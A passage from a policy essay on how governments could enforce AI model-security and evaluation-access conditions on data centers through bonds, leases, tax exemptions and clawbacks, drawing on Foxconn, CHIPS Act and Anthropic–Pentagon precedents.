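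Payment on performance did not protect the money public bodies had spent in advance, because neither the state nor the village of Mount Pleasant could withhold a road it had already built. Urban Milwaukee's *The True Costs of New Foxconn Deal* counts $168 million of state spending on roads and $256 million of local spending on sewers, water and other items by the time of the renegotiation.

The village did, however, have a guarantee that Foxconn would pay at least the property tax due on $1.4 billion of new property value for 30 years. Racine County says this figure was meant to bring in enough tax to repay the local debt. The actual value fell short, and Foxconn has paid nearly $30 million since 2024 to cover the resulting tax shortfall, according to Urban Milwaukee's *Foxconn Paid Mount Pleasant $15 Million Make-Up Fee in 2025*.

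The village could collect even though Foxconn held the money, because a formula set the amount, the village needed the revenue, and collecting it did not require shutting anything down. Microsoft is now building data centers on land once meant for Foxconn, and WPR reports that Microsoft has guaranteed an assessed value of at least $1.4 billion by 2028.

The 2021 renegotiation was reasonable because jobs are divisible. A state that gets a tenth of the jobs can pay a tenth of the money. But a developer that protects nine of the ten places where it stores a model has not provided nine-tenths of the security, because a thief needs only one copy. If a developer fell behind on security and an agency agreed to pay less for weaker security, the agency could end up with almost no protection.

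### How often governments collect

Little systematic evidence exists on how often governments enforce clawbacks, partly because many agencies don't publish what they recover. In 2012 Good Jobs First, a group that tracks business subsidies, examined 238 state programs. About three-quarters had penalties for companies that broke their promises, but few published how they had enforced those penalties.

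A government may settle for part of the money it is owed, as Ohio did with General Motors' factory at Lordstown. The company had received about $60 million in state tax credits and had promised to keep the factory running until at least 2027, but it stopped production there in 2019. In 2020 Ohio ordered it to repay $28 million and spend another $12 million on the local community. By then General Motors was building a battery plant nearby with LG, which gave the state a reason to be lenient.

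If an agency is likely to settle for half of what an AI developer owes, the agency needs to set the original sum at twice the amount it wants to recover.

### State tax exemptions for data centers

Many states exempt data centers from sales tax on their equipment, and some already make companies pay the tax later if they break their promises. To qualify in Texas, a data center has had to invest at least $200 million within five years and create at least 20 jobs. If it misses these targets, the state can revoke the exemption and collect the unpaid tax on past purchases, with interest and penalties.

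Virginia relies more on renewal. In 2023 it offered to extend its exemption from 2035 to 2040 for companies that invested $35 billion and created 1,000 jobs, and to 2050 for those that invested $100 billion and created 2,500. Neither state's tests cover what the computers do, but a legislature could also require a security certificate.

These exemptions may reach the developer more directly than a ground lease does, because the company that buys the chips gets the tax relief. That company is often the developer, even if another company owns the building.

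The state could also keep its leverage by making the exemption renewable every year. The developer that buys $6 billion of chips a year would lose $360 million if the state refused to renew for a year. With the same chances of detection and enforcement as in the bond example, the expected penalty is $144 million, enough to make compliance worthwhile. As with export licenses, annual renewal works poorly against a developer that buys all its chips at once, because it would not need the exemption again until it replaced them. Until then, the state would need a clawback like the one in Texas.

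Tax exemptions are an expensive way to get leverage. AI Now Institute's *Economic Development* reports that the few states that have calculated their returns lose between 52 and 70 cents for every dollar of sales tax they give up for data centers. The institute campaigns against these subsidies, and its figures exclude any value from safety conditions. Still, a state would give up $360 million a year for leverage it could get from a bond at almost no cost to the public. Adding safety conditions makes more sense if the state would have granted the exemption anyway.

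Some governments have raised taxes on data centers after companies built them, as Vernon's theory would predict. In 2025 Henrico County, Virginia, raised its tax on data center equipment from $0.40 to $2.60 per $100 of assessed value. On equipment assessed at $1 billion, the yearly bill rises from $4 million to $26 million. Minnesota has repealed its sales tax exemption for the electricity that data centers use. These changes apply to both safe and unsafe developers, so they don't enforce safety conditions by themselves. But a legislature could restore the lower rate for sites with a current security certificate.

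Tax credits that a company can sell are harder to recover. *Turning the data center boom into long-term, local prosperity* (Goetzel et al., 2026) describes a New Jersey program that offers AI companies up to $250 million in tradeable tax credits for investing a similar amount in the state's technology sector. Once a company has sold its credits, it holds cash, and the buyer may not have known about a breach. A state that wants to attach a safety obligation should therefore check compliance before it issues the credits.

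### How large a bond should be

The $250 million minimum bond in the earlier example assumes annual inspections. If inspectors came only every three years, with the same 40% chance that a breach is caught and punished, the developer could save $300 million before each visit, and the minimum would rise to $750 million.

The bond would probably cost much less than compliance. If an insurer charged 2% a year to guarantee $250 million, the developer would pay $5 million a year. Putting the same amount in escrow might cost it $15 million a year, if the money earned 4% there and could have earned 10% in the business. Finding an insurer may be harder than paying for the bond, because insurers have long records of how often builders fail to finish bridges but almost none of how often AI developers fail security checks.

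The amount of a bond is simpler to choose in coal mining. American mining companies have to post enough to cover the cost of restoring the land, so the regulator can pay for the work if a company doesn't. An agency can't set a bond for model security this way, because money can't undo the copying of a model's weights.

The coal bonds also show why a third party should hold or guarantee the money. Some states let large companies "self-bond", accepting the company's own promise to pay. Alpha Natural Resources, Arch Coal and Peabody Energy went bankrupt in 2015 and 2016 with more than $2 billion of these promises outstanding. An AI developer with high revenue might ask for the same treatment even if it spends more than it earns.

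The $250 million is based on what the developer saves by breaking its promise, but under the legal rule against penalties, a court would compare it with the loss the government could have expected. Courts are more willing to accept an agreed sum when the actual damage is hard to prove, as it is here, which helps the agency somewhat. A schedule with $1 million for a late report and $250 million for leaving a model's weights unprotected would be easier to defend than the same sum for every breach. Congress could also set the amounts by statute.

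### Who judges a breach

In Wisconsin, Foxconn reports its jobs and investments and pays an outside accounting firm to check them. A state agency then decides how much to award, and the state auditor reviews the decision. According to the Wisconsin Legislative Audit Bureau's *Electronics and Information Technology Manufacturing Zone Program* (2022), the accountants could not verify how many hours 69 employees had worked outside the state, so the agency excluded all of those employees' wages, including $4.4 million for work in Wisconsin. Foxconn still had enough other employees to earn the maximum credit for jobs.

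The same rule would suit model security. If a developer couldn't show who had access to a model's weights during part of the year, the agency would count that period as a failure, which would give the developer a reason to keep good records.

AI Now Institute's *Establish Public Benefit Conditions on All Federal Investment in AI* argues for automatic clawbacks based on independent data instead of the company's own statements. For job promises, it suggests using the wage records that employers file for unemployment insurance. No government database shows whether a developer guards its models, so an assessor would have to produce the evidence. The developer could pay for the assessment, but the agency should choose the assessor, because one chosen by the developer might hesitate to fail a client.

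The financial instrument affects who has to wait during a dispute. An insurer that issues a performance bond may investigate and contest a claim. A bank that issues a standby letter of credit has to pay when it receives the documents listed in the letter, even if the developer denies breaking its promise. If the listed document were a certificate from the assessor, the agency could have the money within days. A mistaken certificate would be expensive for the developer, so the agency could keep the money in escrow while an independent panel reviewed the decision.

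### Writing a trigger

A trigger is the event that lets the agency collect. The CHIPS Act bans "material expansion", a term open to dispute, but the Commerce Department made it measurable. NIST's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that, for an existing factory, it generally means raising capacity more than 5% above the figure in the company's agreement. A chip factory's capacity is the number of silicon wafers that can start production each year.

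But this definition counts only growth from adding a cleanroom, a production line or other physical space. A company that increased its output by putting better machines in the same room might therefore stay within the limit.

Safety obligations are harder to define than job counts or factory capacity. Two auditors who count the jobs on a payroll should get about the same number. Security depends on what an attacker might try, so a developer can pass every required test and still have a weakness that nobody thought to test for.

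An agency could check a trigger like this one:

> The developer forfeits $250 million if it offers customers a model trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations from this site before the testing institute has had 30 consecutive days of working access to it. The model files at the institute and at the site must have the same digital fingerprint.

The institute's own records would show how long it had access. A digital fingerprint, a short code computed from a file, changes if anyone alters the file, so the developer couldn't submit one model and run another. The number of calculations would be harder to confirm, though the agency could compare the developer's figure with the number of chips used and how long they ran. The lease would also have to define how much further training makes a new model, or every small update would start another 30-day wait.

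An agency could not check this one reliably:

> The developer forfeits $250 million if it fails to cooperate with evaluators in good faith or to take reasonable steps to keep its models safe.

A judge could hear witnesses and then decide what "good faith" and "reasonable" mean, but an assessor certifying a breach in a few days would have to make a judgment that the developer would dispute.

The 30-day testing clause guarantees access, but it doesn't require the model to pass. To make the payment depend on the results, the agency would have to define a dangerous result when it signed the lease, years before some of the models covered by the lease existed.

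## Whether a government would use these powers

An agency could write a clear trigger, hold a large bond and still do nothing when a developer breaks its promise. Skeptics plausibly argue that the government comes to depend on the data centers, the officials who set the conditions leave, and agencies then waive the conditions to protect projects they have promoted. If they are right, *q*, the chance of a sanction once the agency has found a breach, stays close to zero.

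### Dependence on the data centers

A president who wants growth before an election has an obvious reason to leave the largest technology companies alone. Chen, in *The Big AI State*, puts the five largest companies' investment in AI and data centers in 2025 at about $342 billion, and cites an estimate by the economist Jason Furman that the US economy would hardly have grown in the first half of that year without such spending. Four of those companies plan to spend up to about $740 billion in 2026, according to Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree* (2026).

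The economic dependence on data centers may be weaker than it looks. Furman estimates in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026) that building them has so far raised GDP by only about 0.3%, and most of the money pays for imports. Local governments can depend on them far more. Virginia's legislative auditors found in 2024 that data centers supplied as much as 31% of one locality's revenue.

Public agencies also depend on the models. GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's AI platform, had almost 1.7 million users by July 2026, according to Nextgov's *GenAI.mil records almost 1.7M users, plans new model additions* (2026). *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* (Udinmwen, 2026) also reports that companies building on the nine Army bases must be able to keep the base running for 14 days if the public grid fails. If the Army evicted one of these companies, it might lose its emergency power.

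But the government depends on the industry more than on any one company, as a dispute in 2026 showed. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, refused to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. *Military AI Policy by Contract* (Tillipman, 2026) cites a Washington Post report that commanders relied on Claude so heavily that the administration was prepared to use government powers to keep it until a replacement was ready. The Pentagon nevertheless declared the company a supply chain risk and canceled its contracts. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon within hours.

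Because the Pentagon depended on Claude, the government delayed part of the sanction and went ahead with the rest. The Pentagon wanted to keep using Claude for up to six more months while forbidding other contractors to use it, a contradiction that Anthropic pointed out in court, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The case is weaker evidence that a government would enforce safety obligations, because the Pentagon was fighting for something it badly wanted. It might not accept the same disruption over a missed evaluation.

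### Changes of administration

President Trump revoked Biden's order on AI sites six months after Biden signed it. How easily new officials can drop a condition depends on where their predecessors put it.

| Where the condition is | Who could undo it | What that would take |
|---|---|---|
| Executive order | The president | A signature |
| Lease or other contract | The agency and the company together | An amendment, or the agency's silence after a breach |
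| Statute | Congress, usually with the president | A new law, although the president may decline to enforce the old one |

A contract term lasts only while at least one side wants to keep it. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" language into its AI contracts within 180 days. Anthropic wanted to keep the restrictions in its existing terms, so it could refuse to change them. With a safety obligation, the government is the side that wants the term kept. If new officials don't want it, the developer will agree to drop it.

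Tillipman adds that contracts bind only the companies that sign them and are made without the public debate that goes into a statute. OpenAI negotiated its Pentagon agreement in a few days and, after a public backlash, announced changes on social media within the week.

New officials may also introduce terms that conflict with the safety conditions. The General Services Administration (GSA), which buys for civilian agencies, has proposed a clause that would stop AI systems from refusing work because of a company's own discretionary policies. A developer's sales contract might then discourage safeguards that its lease requires. The developer could argue that a safeguard required by a lease is no longer discretionary, but it would be better if the leasing agency and the GSA settled this beforehand.

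Statutes last longer, but presidents can choose not to enforce them. In 2024 Congress required the Chinese company ByteDance to give up control of TikTok's American business or lose access to American app stores. The Supreme Court upheld the law in January 2025. President Trump then told the Justice Department not to enforce it and extended the deadline several times, although the law allowed only one 90-day extension. A deal closed in January 2026.

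Weak wording makes it easier for a government not to use its powers. The AI Now Institute notes that many conditions in the CHIPS Act program were not legally binding. For example, the Commerce Department could only encourage companies not to buy back their own shares, and one of the first awards went to a company in the middle of a multibillion-dollar buyback.

Turnover among officials can also help enforcement, because new officials have less reason to defend a project that somebody else announced. Governor Scott Walker championed Wisconsin's deal with Foxconn, but under his successor, Tony Evers, the state refused to pay.

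A developer should therefore consider the next administration as well as the current one. The federal government generally has six years to sue for damages over a broken contract. If the current administration has a 10% chance of acting on a breach and the next one has a 60% chance, the chance that at least one of them acts is 64%. The next administration can act only if the evidence survives and the current one hasn't signed away the claim. Congress could require any waiver of a safety obligation to be public and to expire after a year, so that outgoing officials could not permanently forgive a breach.

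### Agencies that promote the projects they police

When the Energy Department chose its first four data center sites, it called them a step toward "the next Manhattan Project" (DOE, 2025). The administration is also using federal land to get around growing local opposition, according to SEJ's *Trump Admin Is Repurposing Federal Land for A.I. Data Centers* (2026). An official who has promised speed to the president and jobs to a governor won't want to announce that the tenant has failed a security inspection.

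The same department has approved weak security plans in a hurry before. A 2009 program to modernize the electricity grid required every company that received a grant to carry out a cybersecurity plan, and IFP cites the program as a precedent for tying security to federal help. But when the department's inspector general reviewed five of the plans in 2012, three were incomplete. The inspector general attributed this partly to the speed of the program.

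The problem was worse in offshore oil, where the Minerals Management Service sold the leases, collected the royalties and inspected the rigs. After the Deepwater Horizon explosion killed 11 workers in 2010, a presidential commission concluded that the pursuit of revenue had undermined safety oversight. The Interior Department then divided the agency's work among three bodies.

Officials may be reluctant to enforce conditions at a project they promoted, because closing the site would make headlines the next morning. The theft of a model there would also embarrass them, but that embarrassment is uncertain and may come after they have left office. I find this the most convincing of the skeptics' claims, but it is also the easiest to address, because one agency can sign the lease and another can judge breaches.

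### Designs that make action more likely

Graded penalties have some of the best evidence behind them. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) fines repeat air polluters more heavily and watches them more closely. Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) modeled how industrial plants respond, and estimated that pollution damage would be 164% higher if the EPA stopped escalating but collected the same amount in fines. Graded penalties suit breaches that a company can repeat, such as late reports, better than a lapse that lets someone steal a model.

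A benefit that expires automatically ends unless officials renew it. Two Emirati companies' access to American chips works this way. Such deadlines sometimes take effect, as when three federal surveillance powers lapsed in March 2020 because the House and Senate could not agree on how to renew them. But renewal can become routine. Texas has set expiry dates for its state agencies since 1977 and has let most of them continue, usually with changes.

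Lawmakers should attach the expiry date to the benefit. The federal ban on assault weapons had a ten-year limit and lapsed in 2004 when Congress did not renew it. A safety obligation with its own expiry date could lapse the same way while the developer kept its land.

An independent body, rather than the landlord, could decide whether a breach has occurred. In Latin America, governments and operators renegotiated far fewer concessions where a regulator existed, although other differences between the countries may explain part of that. Independence from the president is harder to secure in the United States. In June 2025, President Trump dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which Congress had created as an independent safety regulator. A panel of arbitrators named in the lease might be safer, because neither side could replace them alone.

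The body's decision must also have consequences. The AI Now Institute wants Congress to give agencies a "mandate to enforce", with repayment, termination and a ban on future support for repeated breaches. Since *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), however, courts have generally presumed that they cannot review an agency's decision not to enforce. A statute can overcome that presumption by giving the agency precise instructions. It would be simpler if the panel's finding released the bond without a further agency decision.

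Another way around a reluctant agency is to let others sue. Under the Clean Water Act, people affected by pollution can sue the polluter if the government hasn't. This would work poorly for model security because plaintiffs in federal court must show a concrete injury, and hardly anyone could do so before any weights are stolen.

The False Claims Act avoids that difficulty. It lets a whistleblower sue on the government's behalf over false claims for payment, or false statements made to avoid paying the government, and keep part of the money recovered. Whistleblower cases brought in more than $2.4 billion in the 2024 fiscal year. Some of these cases concern security promises. In 2025, the defense contractor Raytheon and two other companies agreed to pay $8.4 million to settle claims that Raytheon had not met cybersecurity requirements. The former Raytheon engineering director who brought the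 case received about $1.5 million. An AI developer's employee could sue under the same law if the developer falsely certified its security to avoid forfeiting money it owed the government, though the government can ask a court to dismiss the suit.

Published compliance reports cost less than any of these measures. When Massachusetts water suppliers had to mail customers a yearly report on water quality, violations among larger suppliers fell by 30–44%, according to Bennear and Olmstead (2008). Households drink the water, so they had reason to read the report and complain. Fewer people would follow a report on model weights, though insurers, customers and rival developers might.

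Public reports on a site would at least make it harder to drop a promise unnoticed. Seven leading AI companies pledged at the White House in 2023 to test powerful models before releasing them, and by 2025 most had quietly backed away from that pledge, according to Tech Policy Press' *Anthropic's Red Lines Are No Substitute for Public Law*. The reports could state which inspections took place, whether the developer passed and what the agency waived, without describing weaknesses an attacker could use.

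### Political favoritism and payments

The dispute with Anthropic also shows the opposite danger, that officials use strong powers for reasons unrelated to safety. On February 24, 2026, Hegseth gave the company three days to allow all lawful uses of its models. If it refused, the Pentagon would declare it a security risk or invoke the Defense Production Act, a law for securing supplies the military needs, to make it provide Claude without restrictions. The two threats are hard to reconcile, because the first implies that Claude is dangerous and the second that it is essential.

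On February 27, just over an hour before the deadline, the president ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth also barred defense contractors from any business with the company, even business unrelated to the military. In August a federal judge in California ruled that this was unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. According to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), the government had by then retreated from its main security argument and was relying on a lack of "trust". The Pentagon had also kept pursuing a contract with Anthropic immediately after blacklisting it. CBS News' *Judge rules Trump administration illegally punished AI firm Anthropic* reports that the judge permanently barred the administration from enforcing the measures.

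A month later, the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C., voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation under a different law. The majority thought the Pentagon had enough evidence that Claude's built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make the model unreliable in military operations, according to ABC News' *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote in dissent that the law did not cover a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions".

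The ruling lets the Pentagon keep removing Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defense work (Huamani (2026), *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*). In October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the court will probably agree.

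Suppose Anthropic had been running its models on federal land under a lease that required it to remain "trustworthy". The same officials could have tried to close the site over the same argument, because vague conditions make favoritism easier. A narrow trigger, a hearing and an outside panel would have protected the company. An agency also needs them to act quickly on a real breach, since vague conditions are hard to enforce.

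Officials can also use their powers to raise money. In August 2025 Nvidia and AMD agreed to give the US government 15% of their revenue from certain chip sales to China in return for export licenses, although federal law forbids charging a fee for a license application. Chen describes a wider pattern of presidential deal-making with companies, including the government's purchase of shares in Intel. Revenue-sharing deals can weaken safety enforcement, because a government that earns 15% on every sale loses money whenever it refuses a license.

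### Unconstitutional conditions

Under the doctrine of unconstitutional conditions, the government can't withhold a benefit, such as a land lease, for a reason that violates someone's constitutional rights, even if that person had no right to the benefit. *Constitutional Rights Analysis*, a commentary on the Anthropic dispute, cites *Perry v. Sindermann* (1972), about a college teacher who lost his job after criticizing the college's governing board, and *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996), which gave independent government contractors similar protection.

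The government may still decide what its own programs are for. Under a program that funded work against HIV, it could forbid groups to spend the money on promoting prostitution. But the Supreme Court ruled in 2013 that it could not require them to adopt a policy opposing prostitution, because that controlled their speech outside the program. TPAF (2026), a taxpayers' group, argued similarly, in support of Anthropic, that the Pentagon had imposed conditions reaching beyond the contracts in question.

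A duty to guard model weights at a federal site should be safe under this doctrine, since it regulates conduct and concerns the site. A duty to give evaluators access to a model is probably safe too. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court let the government require pesticide makers to submit secret test data in exchange for permission to sell their products, as long as they knew in advance how the government might use the data. But a lease that forbade a developer to criticize the administration would almost certainly fail, and so might one that dictated which political opinions its models could express.

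Permits for private land are subject to a further test. In *Nollan v. California Coastal Commission* (1987), a state agency would let a couple build a larger beach house only if they let the public walk across their land. The Court rejected the condition because it had too little to do with the harm the house might cause. A later case added that the demand must be roughly proportional to that harm. These rules apply when a government demands property or money, so a county that required a $250 million safety bond for a building permit might have to show how the theft of a model relates to land use. A county leasing out its own land would have more freedom to set conditions.

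### What fear of arbitrary action costs

Investors charge for political risk in advance, as they do with infrastructure concessions and, IFP reports, with energy projects whose permits are uncertain. Suppose lenders want 9% interest instead of 7% on a 20-year, $2 billion loan for a data center because they fear officials might close it for political reasons. Yearly payments would rise from about $189 million to $219 million. The extra $30 million is nearly a third of the compliance cost in the running example, but it does not improve safety.

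The increase could also lead the company to build elsewhere. Discounted at 7%, the extra payments have a present value of about $320 million. In the hold-up example, the company preferred the government's site to the next-best one by only $100 million, so it would choose the other site, quite possibly on private land with no safety conditions.

Investors may also press the developer. Loyola University Chicago's *The Government's Block of Anthropic and the Future of AI Procurement* cites a Reuters report that some of Anthropic's investors lobbied for a compromise that would let it keep both its government contracts and its safety commitments. A less determined company might have given up the commitments.

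A government can list breaches and their penalties in advance, which reduces lenders' fear of arbitrary action without weakening the conditions. Lenders can estimate the cost of a $250 million penalty for a listed breach and check whether the borrower is complying, but they can't do either for the risk that a cabinet secretary will penalize a borrower for giving offense.

### Speed, conditions or general law

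IFP proposes Special Compute Zones, regions where companies could quickly build AI clusters of at least 5 gigawatts. In exchange, the companies would meet existing federal security standards, which IFP considers a useful but incomplete baseline. Federal agencies would also help with background checks and simulated attacks, and advise on foreign spying.

Developers get most of the benefit of speed before the site opens, so it gives them more reason to sign than to keep complying. The security help continues after that, but an agency could hardly punish poor security by withdrawing that help. IFP also proposes using the Defense Production Act, the law that Hegseth threatened to use against Anthropic, to finance and speed up projects. IFP evidently sees the danger of arbitrary action, since it joined a brief supporting Anthropic in the Washington appeal.

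The AI Now Institute would prefer no data centers on public land. If Congress allows them, the institute's *Enact Enforceable Conditions on Data Center Development on Federal Land and Waters* proposes that public research institutions own and run them, and that none of their work support weapons or immigration enforcement. Data centers that use local water or regional power lines would need state and local approval. Most of the other conditions concern energy, taxes and public reporting.

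Public ownership would solve part of the problem, because the government could control the building without evicting anyone. But it wouldn't guarantee safety. The federal government owned the Hanford plutonium works in Washington State, which became the country's most contaminated nuclear site. Commercial developers would also keep training their most capable models elsewhere, under whatever rules applied there.

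The administration puts speed first. Hegseth wrote in a January 2026 memo that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". There is also a safety argument for speed. A developer that builds in Texas instead of Abu Dhabi stays within reach of American courts, inspectors and counterintelligence officers, and a demanding lease that drives it abroad may protect nobody. But this argument doesn't require granting land without conditions. A company that gains two years from a federal site could accept a moderate security duty and still benefit, and the government has the most leverage to ask for one before it grants the site.

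Other critics think safety rules belong in general law. Tillipman and Tech Policy Press are mainly concerned with how the government uses AI, but their objection to making policy through contracts also applies to leases. A law could cover every developer above a certain size, on public or private land, and wouldn't depend on whether a landlord still had something to withhold. Officials would also find it harder to single out one company under a rule that applied to all of them.

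Such a law would be hard to pass and enforce. Congress has been slow to regulate technology, and the TikTok case shows that a president can ignore a clear statute for a year. An agency can write a lease now. If Congress later applied the lease's security standard everywhere, the lease would be easier to enforce, because a developer could no longer escape the standard by moving to private land.
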